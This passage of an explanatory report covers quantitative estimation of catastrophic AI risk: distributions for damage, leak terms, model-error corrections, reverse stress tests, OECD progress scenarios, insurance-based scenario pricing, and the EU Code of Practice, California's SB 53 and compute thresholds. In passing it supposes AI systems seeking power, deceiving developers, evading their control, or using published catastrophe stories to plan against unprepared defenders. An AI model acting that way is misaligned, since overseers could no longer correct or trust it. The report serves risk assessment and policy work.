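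SaferAI avoids this mistake. It uses beta distributions for probabilities and PERT distributions, a related family, for quantities such as damage. Its software fits the limits of a PERT distribution to the expert's stated confidence, so those limits can lie beyond the lowest and highest values the expert gave. But the distributions still have limits, which Murray and colleagues chose deliberately as a way of "completely preventing unrealistic or impossible estimates". That works for a probability, which can't exceed 100%. But damage has no natural limit short of the size of the economy, and an analyst may call a loss unrealistic only because they have never seen one that large.

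PERT distributions also make values near the upper limit very rare. In an invented example where an attack most likely causes $1 million in damage and can cause between $100,000 and $10 million, only about one draw in 860 is above $8 million. Murray and colleagues mention lognormal distributions, which have no upper limit, as a possible extension for costs. These allow larger losses, but the modeller has to decide how quickly the probability of loss falls as losses grow, usually with hardly any data.

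### Scenarios outside the model

A total can't include scenarios that nobody has modelled. The bowtie covers six threats and leaves out, among other things, misuse of AI that causes a disaster without any loss of control. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds for this reason.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes how the pursuit of accuracy leaves more of the total risk unmodelled. SaferAI often had to narrow a scenario to get defensible numbers. In the scenario where criminals steal logins for resale, buyers could use them in many ways, but SaferAI modelled only their use in ransomware attacks. Covering much more of the total cyber risk would require many more models. Entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method, because they have no baseline to multiply.

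Modellers can add a "leak" term, which is the probability that the event happens through some route outside the model. With a leak probability *ℓ* and modelled routes that succeed independently with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the total is

P(event) = 1 − (1 − *ℓ*) × (1 − *p*₁) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

If the modelled routes to loss of control have a combined probability of 12.8% and the leak is 5%, the total is about 17%. Murray and colleagues recognise that this term matters, but set it to zero to keep a first version simple. Both 5% and zero are guesses, but almost nobody believes the leak is zero.

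A risk total that omits some scenarios is a lower bound only if the modelled scenarios aren't overestimated. If a model left out half of the real risk but overstated the other half threefold, its total would be too high.

### Errors in the model itself

An estimate can also be wrong because the reasoning behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability of disaster is really the probability given that the argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

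P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance that its system causes a catastrophe. Suppose also that there is a 0.1% chance that the argument behind this figure has a serious flaw, and that the risk is 1% if it does (all three numbers are invented). The overall probability is then about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the possibility that the argument is flawed (0.001 × 0.01).

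| Calculated probability | Overall probability, with the same chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | About 10 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 11 in a million |
| 1 in a thousand | 1.01 in a thousand |
| 12.8% | 12.79% |

The correction is much larger than very low estimates but hardly changes high ones. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper that discusses the argument, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no human reasoning is reliable enough to support.

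A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw may be an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite research estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in everyday use. They distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, for instance, understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the yield was 15 megatons rather than the four to eight they expected.

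The bowtie modellers ran their simulation in a spreadsheet and confirmed it with separate code. That is a good check for calculation errors, but it wouldn't reveal a mislabelled severity figure or a doubtful assumption, such as that the barriers are independent.

A flaw in the model could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but argue that when the calculated risk is one in a billion, practically any other value is higher. That argument doesn't apply to the bowtie. If there is a 50% chance that its structure is seriously wrong, and the true risk in that case is 2%, the overall estimate falls to 7.4%. If the true risk in that case is 60%, the estimate rises to 36%. Model error is therefore a reason to distrust the narrow interval, but not a reason to move the estimate in a particular direction.

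Another objection is that the risk of a flaw in an argument never disappears, so no activity could be shown to be safe. Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments reduce this risk. If two arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. Safety arguments for AI may be less independent than this, since several could rely on the same tests.

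The weakest part of the method is P(*X* | not *A*), the risk if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest term to estimate. If it were 0.01% instead of 1% in the developer's example, the overall probability would be only 1.1 in a million. The formula is therefore better for testing a claim of safety than for producing a new estimate. If the risk after a failed argument could be 1%, a developer who claims a risk of one in a million should explain why the chance of a flaw is well below one in 10,000.

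### Reasons an estimate may be too high

Most current models include better tools for attackers but no change in defences. SaferAI left out new defences because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. That assumption may be right for a one-year forecast, but it becomes less plausible over longer periods, as companies fix weaknesses and use AI to find more. In the invented cyberattack example, a more capable model raised the expected loss to $60 million a year. If better defences bring the success rate back down from 3% to 2%, the expected loss falls to $40 million. Attackers also change their methods, as Jackson and colleagues note, so a static model doesn't always overstate risk.

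SaferAI also assumes that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI. It suggests adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets that access, but leaves it out because recent reports show that determined people can still get around safeguards. The omission will matter more if safeguards improve.

Experts may overestimate threats that are new to them. Forecasters overestimated novices' success in the laboratory trial, but one trial with mid-2025 models doesn't establish a general bias. Motives can also distort a model in either direction. Ord and colleagues observe that people who build a risk model with a preferred answer in mind tend to reach it, whether they advocate a technology or protest against it.

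A heavy tail can also be an assumption, as it is in Perrier's lookalike distributions. As an invented example, suppose ordinary failures cost $1 million on average, and an analyst adds a 1% chance that a failure is extreme and costs $50 million on average. Extreme failures then account for about a third of the expected loss, even though none has been observed.

The bowtie's total is slightly too high. It adds the probabilities of the six threats as if they were mutually exclusive, although an AI could easily both seek power and deceive its developers. If the threats are independent, the most likely values give a total of 11.8%, not 12.4%.

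### Evidence that could settle the question

Forecasts of ordinary events can show whether an analyst's ranges are too narrow. If an analyst publishes 90% ranges for 20 quantities, such as the number of ransoms that small businesses pay next year, about 18 of the true values should fall inside. If the forecasts are independent and each range really has a 90% chance of containing the true value, there is only about a 1% chance that 14 or fewer do. If most of the misses are above the ranges, that suggests the model understates risk, and if most are below, that suggests it overstates risk.

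Ord and colleagues recommend a similar test for models of catastrophe. If a model also gives probabilities for smaller and more common disasters, researchers can compare those with the historical record. That record is poor for cyberattacks. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop noted that damage estimates vary widely between sources and that databases of software flaws rarely show whether AI played a part. Modellers also need recent attacks that didn't involve AI as a baseline, and these will become harder to find.

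Researchers could test the independence of barriers more directly. Suppose they stage 1,000 attempts to get an AI past two barriers, and each barrier misses 500. If the failures are independent, about 250 attempts should get past both. If 400 do, multiplying the two failure rates understates the risk by more than a third. Researchers could also track attempts and successes separately to find out how quickly defenders adapt. If attempts rise while the success rate falls, that would suggest a static model's forecasts are too high.

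Ten years without loss of control would provide very little evidence about the total risk. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2070, a total of 12.8% implies a 97% chance of no loss of control in the next ten years, and a total of 60% implies an 81% chance. That outcome would therefore be only about 1.2 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

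## Building scenarios and stress tests

If a risk model leaves out its worst scenario, decades could pass before anyone learns this from outcomes. Modellers therefore have to search deliberately for missing scenarios and need a way to choose among the ones they find.

### Making a set of scenarios

An analyst starts by dividing the possible harms into categories. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives four examples for frontier AI: disrupted transport, compromised energy systems, engineered diseases and military escalation. The categories shouldn't overlap, or the analyst will count some losses twice. An attack that cuts the power to an airport could fall under transport or energy, so the analyst has to assign it to one of them.

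An analyst can't describe every event in a category, so they pick one or a few to represent the rest. One is often too few, as in the earlier example with the rare $90.1 million losses, where a typical attack costs a tenth of the average and no attack costs close to it. Two cases, one ordinary and one extreme, would represent this category well.

The next step is to write out the chain of events for each case, from the source of danger to the harm. A useful chain includes who acts at each step and what could stop them. In one example from Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in someone else's laboratory and spreads it in New York subway cars. The authorities could intervene by watching for such requests to AI systems, checking laboratories for the ingredients or warning transit operators.

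Whether to attach probabilities to scenarios depends on the decision. Touzet and colleagues argue that analysts need estimates to support real trade-offs and scenarios to give a comprehensive picture. But a hospital planning for a week without its computers can learn a lot without knowing how likely such an outage is.

Experts need a specific scenario to estimate damage, but the probability of a radioactive bomb exploding on one street corner on one particular morning is close to zero. The probability therefore has to cover the whole category that the scenario represents, such as any radioactive bomb exploding in a large US city within a year. If the analyst doesn't define the category, two experts can give very different probabilities for the same scenario just because they have different categories in mind.

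### Starting from a capability or from a harm

Analysts can build a chain of events forwards from a capability. Suppose an AI model finds a serious flaw in widely used software (all the numbers here are invented). There is an 80% chance the maker fixes the flaw before criminals use it. If it doesn't, there is a 75% chance that defenders contain the attack within a day, at a cost of $10 million, and a 25% chance that it spreads and costs $1 billion. The chance of the worst outcome is 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%, and the expected loss is $51.5 million. Engineers call a diagram of these branches an event tree.

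To build a fault tree, the analyst works in the other direction, starting with a harm, such as hospitals across a region losing their patient records for a week, and working out what could cause it. The main system and the backup would both have to fail. Attackers might destroy both, but an AI agent with permission to manage them might also delete both by mistake. An analyst who started from hacking ability would probably miss the accidental deletion. Fault trees, however, only cover harms that someone has already thought of.

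In a reverse stress test, the analyst also works backwards, but from a stated loss to what would have to be true for it to happen. Banks use this method to find events that could put them out of business. For the invented cyberattack estimate of $20 million a year, the analyst might look for ways the loss could reach $1 billion, 50 times as much.

| What changes | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
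| Number of attackers only | 5,000 attackers instead of 100 |
| Success rate only | Every attempt succeeds, instead of 2% |
| Damage only | $50 million per success instead of $1 million |
| All three | 400 attackers, 5% success rate, $5 million per success |
| Type of attack | One attack on a software supplier hits 200 customers, who lose $5 million each |

In the earlier sensitivity analysis, setting all four inputs to the high ends of their ranges gave a loss of $720 million. A loss of $1 billion therefore requires either an input outside its range or a different kind of attack. The scenario in the last row is the most worrying because it needs only one group of attackers to succeed once. Identity checks would do little about it, but a quick way to cut off an attacker's access might help a lot.

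A reverse stress test does not assign probabilities, so the analyst still has to judge which routes to the loss are credible. It also misses routes that nobody thinks of, but starting from the loss makes it harder to consider only the familiar ones.

### Scenarios of AI progress

Some scenarios describe future AI capabilities without specifying any harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses four such scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, built the scenarios from published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends.

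| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What leads there |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Larger training runs stop paying off, or investment falls, and no breakthrough follows |
| Progress slows | Do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, while people review important decisions | Current methods mature and bring only small gains |
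| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on computers that take people up to a month, with broad human direction | Investment in larger training runs continues, or new methods matter as much as those of the past decade |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work and revise their own plans, though robots mostly lag behind | Larger training runs and breakthroughs combine with growing help from AI in developing AI |

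Hobbs and colleagues compare a stall in AI progress to passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The four scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Each scenario also has variants that drop this assumption, in which, for example, AI forgets what it learns or advances only in digital work.

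Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider future progress too uncertain. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict it, and the evidence wasn't strong enough to rule out any of the four scenarios. That doesn't make the scenarios equally likely. A developer who gives each one a 25% chance is adding an assumption that Hobbs and colleagues avoided. (The AI Futures Project, by contrast, did give a probability in its worked example.)

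The scenarios use information up to October 2025, and one of their figures is already out of date. In the stall scenario, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, levels off at about four hours of human work, double the length at the time of the analysis. All of METR's estimates of this horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, are longer than that. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes. Anyone using the scenarios should first check what current systems can do.

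Someone setting a safeguard can use the four scenarios to find out when it would stop working. Suppose a developer has staff approve every important action an AI agent takes. These approvals are realistic if progress stalls or slows, because people would still define the tasks and check the main decisions. If progress continues, an agent may do a month's professional work with little supervision, and the staff may not be able to keep up. The developer can decide in advance what should replace the approvals and which capability should trigger the change.

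The OECD scenarios don't show how much an automatic monitor is worth, but the developer can calculate how likely a scenario would have to be to justify the cost. Suppose the monitor costs $5 million a year and prevents $50 million in losses if progress accelerates, but none otherwise (invented figures). It is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 10%. People who disagree about the exact chance may still agree that it is above 10%. The $50 million estimate has to come from a separate risk model, because the scenarios cover the abilities of AI systems and not the number of attackers or the damage they do.

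The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* presents its scenarios as tools for stress-testing policy, not as predictions. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking, so the number that end badly is no guide to how likely a bad future is.

### Stories that underwriters price

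*Dark Speculation* combines invented catastrophes with estimates of their probability and cost. Carpenter and colleagues want to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is the tendency to believe that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. They sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Each round of their process moves one from the last group into the imagined group:

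1. An agency, which could be a public body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is within a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have actually happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates for observed and imagined catastrophes into one figure.
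5. It publishes the story and the figures for decision-makers to use, then starts on a new story.

The underlying model is a jump process, which separates gradual change from sudden losses:

*X*(*t*) = *αt* + *σw*(*t*) − (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ)

*X*(*t*) is the running total of gains and losses after *t* years. The first term is a steady trend and the second is small random fluctuation. Each *Z* is the loss from one catastrophe, and *n* is the number of catastrophes so far. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per year, and the chance of a new one doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened. If the average loss per catastrophe is *ξ*, the expected loss from catastrophes is *λ* × *ξ* per year. Underwriters estimate only *λ* and *ξ* and ignore the gradual changes.

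Here is an invented example:

| Catastrophe | Expected number per year | Cost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data theft (observed) | 0.5 | $20 million | $10 million |
| Collapse of a cloud provider (imagined) | 0.01 | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Engineered epidemic (imagined) | 0.001 | $100 billion | $100 million |

The expected loss is $160 million a year, compared with $10 million in an estimate based only on past events. Including the two imagined catastrophes also raises the standard deviation of the yearly loss from about $14 million to about $3.2 billion.

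Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the expected loss. But they compare that analyst's figure with the underwriters', not with the true risk. If the epidemic's true rate is once in 100,000 years, the correct total is $61 million. The underwriters' total is then $99 million too high, while the total from the analyst who ignored both imagined catastrophes is only $51 million too low. Speculation improves the estimate only if the underwriters are reasonably accurate.

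Several other assumptions could fail. The model requires the average cost of a catastrophe to be finite, which isn't guaranteed for very heavy tails. It also assumes that catastrophes are unrelated, though Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that one attack can set off others, for instance after criminals discover a new exploit. If each attack triggers an average of 0.5 more, the total number of attacks doubles. Carpenter and colleagues expect the model can be modified to include such links.

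The formulas are also inconsistent when several stories belong to the same category, since one adds their expected losses and another averages them. Ten stories with an expected loss of $10 million each would give the category an expected loss of either $100 million or $10 million. Adding makes sense if the stories are separate events, and averaging if they are repeated estimates of one risk. The agency would have to decide which they are before combining their losses.

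### Why the writers shouldn't set the probabilities

Carpenter and colleagues keep the scenario writers and the underwriters apart so that the underwriters can be sceptical. Someone who spends months imagining a catastrophe may start to believe in it. An underwriter who did not help write the scenario can accept that the event would kill millions and still give it a probability near zero.

The separation works only if the underwriters reduce the probability enough. If a writer makes the loss ten times as large, the underwriters must cut the probability more than tenfold for the expected loss to fall. Carpenter and colleagues assume that experienced underwriters can correct exaggerated stories, but they don't test this. They also consider what happens if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. A single inflated estimate could then push the total above the level at which a regulator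 would prohibit or delay an AI system. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance it.

The rounds should also be independent of each other. A team that returns to the same category may work faster, but a new team is more likely to notice something different.

### Copying the terrorism insurance exercise

The US Treasury already runs part of this process for terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set up a programme in which the government shares the cost of very large terrorist attacks with insurers. In 2016 the Treasury added an annual "data call", which describes an imaginary attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta at 11am on a Tuesday. The Treasury specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

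In the 2026 scenario, which is closer to AI, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over data centres in Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes.

The main advantage over a voluntary exercise is that more insurers take part. Only the smallest are exempt, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. By one estimate, more than 700 took part in 2017. At Lloyd's of London, an insurance market that has studied disaster scenarios for decades, 57 underwriting firms took part in the 2023 exercises. The terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. In one of its modelled cases, an attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

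The terrorism exercise is a precedent for only half of what *Dark Speculation* proposes, because it asks insurers how large the loss would be but not how likely it is. Insurers also report only what they and the government would have to pay, which can be much less than the total damage. This would be a bigger problem for AI, because an insurer whose policies exclude losses caused by AI could truthfully report a loss of zero. An AI version would have to ask about all the damage, insured or not.

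Carpenter and his co-authors point out that insuring against terrorism seemed hopeless in late 2001, and that insurers now sell this cover in every region of the United States. The government's promise to pay most of the largest losses probably contributed more to this than the data calls, which began 14 years after the programme.

### One model failing across many clients

Insurers can usually rely on their clients not all having losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, its payouts will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500.

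Now suppose all the clients use the same AI model. Nine tenths of each client's risk is still independent, but the other tenth comes from a failure that would hit them all at once. The expected payment stays at about $10 million, but there is now a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 billion loss. Signing up more clients who use the same model would make that loss larger.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It identifies the clearest new problem for insurers as many companies' reliance on a few foundation models, the general-purpose models on which they build their products. Other AI losses often resemble familiar ones, such as those from professional negligence or fraud. The paper cites an Aon broker's remark that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss from one client but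 can't readily price an AI provider's mistake that affects many clients at once.

An insurer could run a stress test by listing the clients that depend on each model and adding up what they would lose if that model failed for a week. The insurer wouldn't need to estimate the probability of a failure, but it would need to know which models its clients use, including those inside software from other suppliers.

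The cover on offer is small compared with such losses. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The head of an AI insurer says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of liability cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He and the other specialist insurers quoted would benefit if the market grew, though Munich Re's limit supports his claim.

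Ordinary business insurance policies may cover some AI losses without mentioning them. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls into this "silent" category. Insurers can therefore have large exposures that they never priced, and clients can't be sure that a claim will succeed. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. The broker Marsh objects that exclusions will increase uncertainty and disputes. Leung and colleagues count a threat as covered if an insurer's public materials describe it as covered, without checking the contracts, so their map probably overstates the available cover.

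GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more hopeful and argues that explicit AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. For catastrophes, it suggests that developers might insure each other through a jointly owned company, or that investors might buy catastrophe bonds, which lose value if a specified disaster happens. Government support is another option. These options would spread a large loss more widely, but someone would still have to estimate how large it could be.

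### Objections and replies

People can overestimate the probability of a vivid scenario, because each added detail makes it less likely but can make it easier to picture and therefore to believe. Suppose the nerve agent plot has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded (invented numbers). No single step looks unlikely, but the whole plot has only about a 3% chance of success.

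In their 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues reply that underwriters would calm exaggerated fears by giving little weight to the least plausible stories. Separating the writers from the underwriters should limit the influence of a writer's enthusiasm, but the underwriters still read the same vivid text. The agency could test the effect by giving half of the underwriters the full story and the other half a one-line description, then asking all of them to estimate the probability of the same category of event. A gap between the groups would show how much the details matter, though part of it might arise because those who read the full story learned of a route to the event that they hadn't considered.

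A chosen set of scenarios can also leave out the worst case. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers tend to imagine events similar to those they already know. They recommend diverse teams and audits of how the teams choose their stories, and argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. But that is true only if decision-makers remember that some scenarios are missing. After seeing prices for 50 catastrophes, they may assume the list is nearly complete, a form of overconfidence that Carpenter and colleagues also mention. Adding an allowance for unlisted events, like the leak term described earlier, would show that the list is incomplete.

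Publishing the stories is also risky. Terrorists could learn from them, and an AI system that has turned against its developers might use them to choose a plan that nobody has prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private, but outsiders would then find it harder to notice what the set omits.

The lack of a loss record is the hardest problem to solve. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that all pricing requires data on how often losses occur and how large they are. The 2026 essay replies that insurers already estimate similar damage from other causes. A destroyed data centre costs the same to rebuild whether or not the attackers used AI. This is a good way to estimate the size of familiar losses, but it doesn't help with their frequency or with damage that has no precedent.

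Carpenter and colleagues also hope that underwriters will improve with practice. But people learn little from practice if they never find out how wrong they were, and underwriters can't check their estimates for an imaginary catastrophe. The agency could include smaller events that are likely to happen soon, such as a one-day failure of a popular AI model, and compare the estimates with the actual costs when one occurs.

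The 2026 essay argues that even inaccurate estimates could be worth the effort if the scenarios lead people to take precautions. For example, a hospital group might discover from an exercise that all its sites depend on the same AI model. It could then arrange a backup without knowing whether the chance of failure is 1% or 10%.

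## What laws require and developers publish

The European Union and California require the largest AI developers to assess severe risks and report on them, but neither requires numerical estimates. A developer can meet its duties by describing a risk with a word such as "moderate", so outsiders may learn little about the assumptions behind that rating.

### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models on the European market. Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to assessing at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

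For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, models the pathways from the AI model to the harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and may proceed only if it is. Under the Code, the estimate "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". It could be the single word "moderate", "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high", or a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros.

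The second form can hide large differences in risk. Suppose a developer calls a yearly probability below 10% "unlikely" and damage of $100 million or more "high". A 9% chance of losing $5 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing $100 million would both count as "unlikely" with "high" damage, although the expected losses are $450 million and $100,000 a year.

The Code is more specific about capability forecasts. Developers sort models into risk tiers and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must justify it, stating their assumptions and uncertainties. They must also describe how their models may change over the next six months.

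A developer could combine these forecasts with its risk estimates, though the Code doesn't require this. In the invented cyberattack example, the expected loss was $20 million a year, or $60 million with a more capable model. If there is a 50% chance that the stronger model arrives halfway through the year, the expected loss for the year is $30 million, compared with $20 million for the current model alone.

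### Safety margins and conditions

Developers who sign the Code must add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that people get around. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which would be a good basis for a margin if a record of it existed.

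Developers decide how large the margin should be. In a hypothetical case, a tier starts at a benchmark score of 60%, scores rise by four points a month and the next assessment is six months away. Progress could add 24 points by then. If the test could also be wrong by five points, the margin should be 29 points, and the developer should treat the tier as reached at 31%. Another developer could choose a margin of five points and call it appropriate. An outsider can't tell which margin is reasonable without seeing the calculation.

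Before releasing a model, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which must include the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. This is the closest the Code comes to a sensitivity analysis of the risk estimate. In the invented example, a developer that could accept an expected loss of up to $30 million might state that its conclusion fails if more than 3% of attacks succeed or there are more than 150 attackers. But it could also write "a major increase in capabilities", which would be far less useful.

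The report must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the model at its full capability. This shows how much the conclusion depends on the safeguards. It doesn't measure uplift as SaferAI does, because the baseline isn't a world without AI.

### What the Code leaves open

Under the Code, developers must use "state of the art" methods for modelling and estimation. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". The definition names no method, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. The Code also doesn't mention expected shortfall or the probability of exceeding a given loss.

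It does offer more guidance on testing capabilities. For example, it suggests repeating a test under different conditions, such as with stronger prompts or different safeguards, to show that the test is sound. A developer that follows this advice might find that a score depends heavily on the set-up, but wouldn't have to account for that uncertainty when estimating harm.

The risk estimate may also have little influence on the decision, because developers must define the tiers by what a model can do, while adding risk estimates is optional. Koessler and colleagues similarly advise relying mainly on capability thresholds while risk estimates remain unreliable.

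AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the requirement to estimate risk a major advance, because developers typically only compare test results with capability thresholds. The requirement makes developers consider probability and severity, but they could derive a risk estimate of "moderate" directly from the same test results, in which case the report would contain little new information.

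The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Developers publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. The Office is therefore in a much better position than outside researchers to ask for ranges and assumptions.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

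California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, puts numbers on the size of a catastrophe. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

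- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Short summaries of this definition can be misleading. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions deaths but not serious injuries. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the three kinds of conduct alongside the damage, as if any one of them were enough. A California State Assembly committee analysis confirms that the law requires both the conduct and the damage.

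The definition leaves out many losses a risk model would include. In early 2025, according to Jackson and colleagues' paper on cyber thresholds, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. Even if every victim had paid the highest ransom demanded, $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a hundredth of the limit. A thousand separate attacks costing $2 million each would not count either, although they would add up to $2 billion.

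Most of SaferAI's scenarios involve criminals who use AI as a tool. If those criminals closely supervise the AI, their attack falls outside the second category, however much damage it does. An estimate of total cyber losses therefore isn't enough to determine how much catastrophic risk there is under SB 53.

The law sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material", and requires neither a sensitivity analysis nor a tail measure. An obvious tail measure, based on the law's definition, is the yearly probability of an incident that costs more than $1 billion. The two invented distributions compared earlier, with tail indices of 3 and 1.2, both had average damage of $1 million per attack. With 20 successful attacks a year, both give an expected loss of $20 million a year, but the yearly chance of at least one attack causing more than $1 billion in damage is about 1 in 170 million with a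 tail index of 3 and 1 in 1,700 with a tail index of 1.2.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

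The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The ban might make a developer nervous about publishing a number, since a vague word is harder to prove wrong. But under the exception, a developer that publishes a carefully explained estimate of 2% should have a good defence if the estimate later turns out to be wrong.

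New York's RAISE Act was still a bill when the Future of Privacy Forum compared it with SB 53. That version set a narrower standard for liability, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The phrase doesn't specify a numerical probability, and the bill's wording isn't a reliable guide to the enacted law.

Incident reports may eventually help analysts check their estimates. In California, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year. Under the EU Code, developers have between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm, and must also include any relevant patterns in near misses. Near misses could be especially useful because they are probably more common than catastrophes. If a risk model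 predicts 50 near misses a year and developers record 500, its builders can correct it without waiting for a catastrophe.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models the rules cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its stricter duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Brookings, the law currently covers about five to eight companies.

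A compute threshold has practical advantages because a developer can estimate compute before training starts and outsiders can check it to some extent. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and to consider how early, how simply and how verifiably a developer can know whether the law applies. A capability threshold would do badly on how early a developer can know, because there is no model to test before training.

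As companies buy more hardware, a fixed compute threshold starts to cover models that are no longer at the frontier. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and suggest that the European Commission raise it or add criteria based on capability.

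Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a dangerous model stay below the threshold. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, it will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, which is below California's threshold but just above the EU's. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, it will take about 4 × 10²³, far below both. These two rates are the low and middle estimates from the earlier table on efficiency gains, and they differ so much that a regulator can't easily predict how long a threshold will remain useful.

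Neither threshold counts inference compute. The EU Code partly compensates by letting developers use inference compute to decide when to run extra tests, and by listing a significant increase in it as one of the reasons for updating a Model Report.

A compute threshold is a reasonable way to choose which developers should produce a risk estimate, as long as someone keeps adjusting it. The threshold doesn't itself estimate risk, and a model above it may be harmless.

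### How developers word their thresholds

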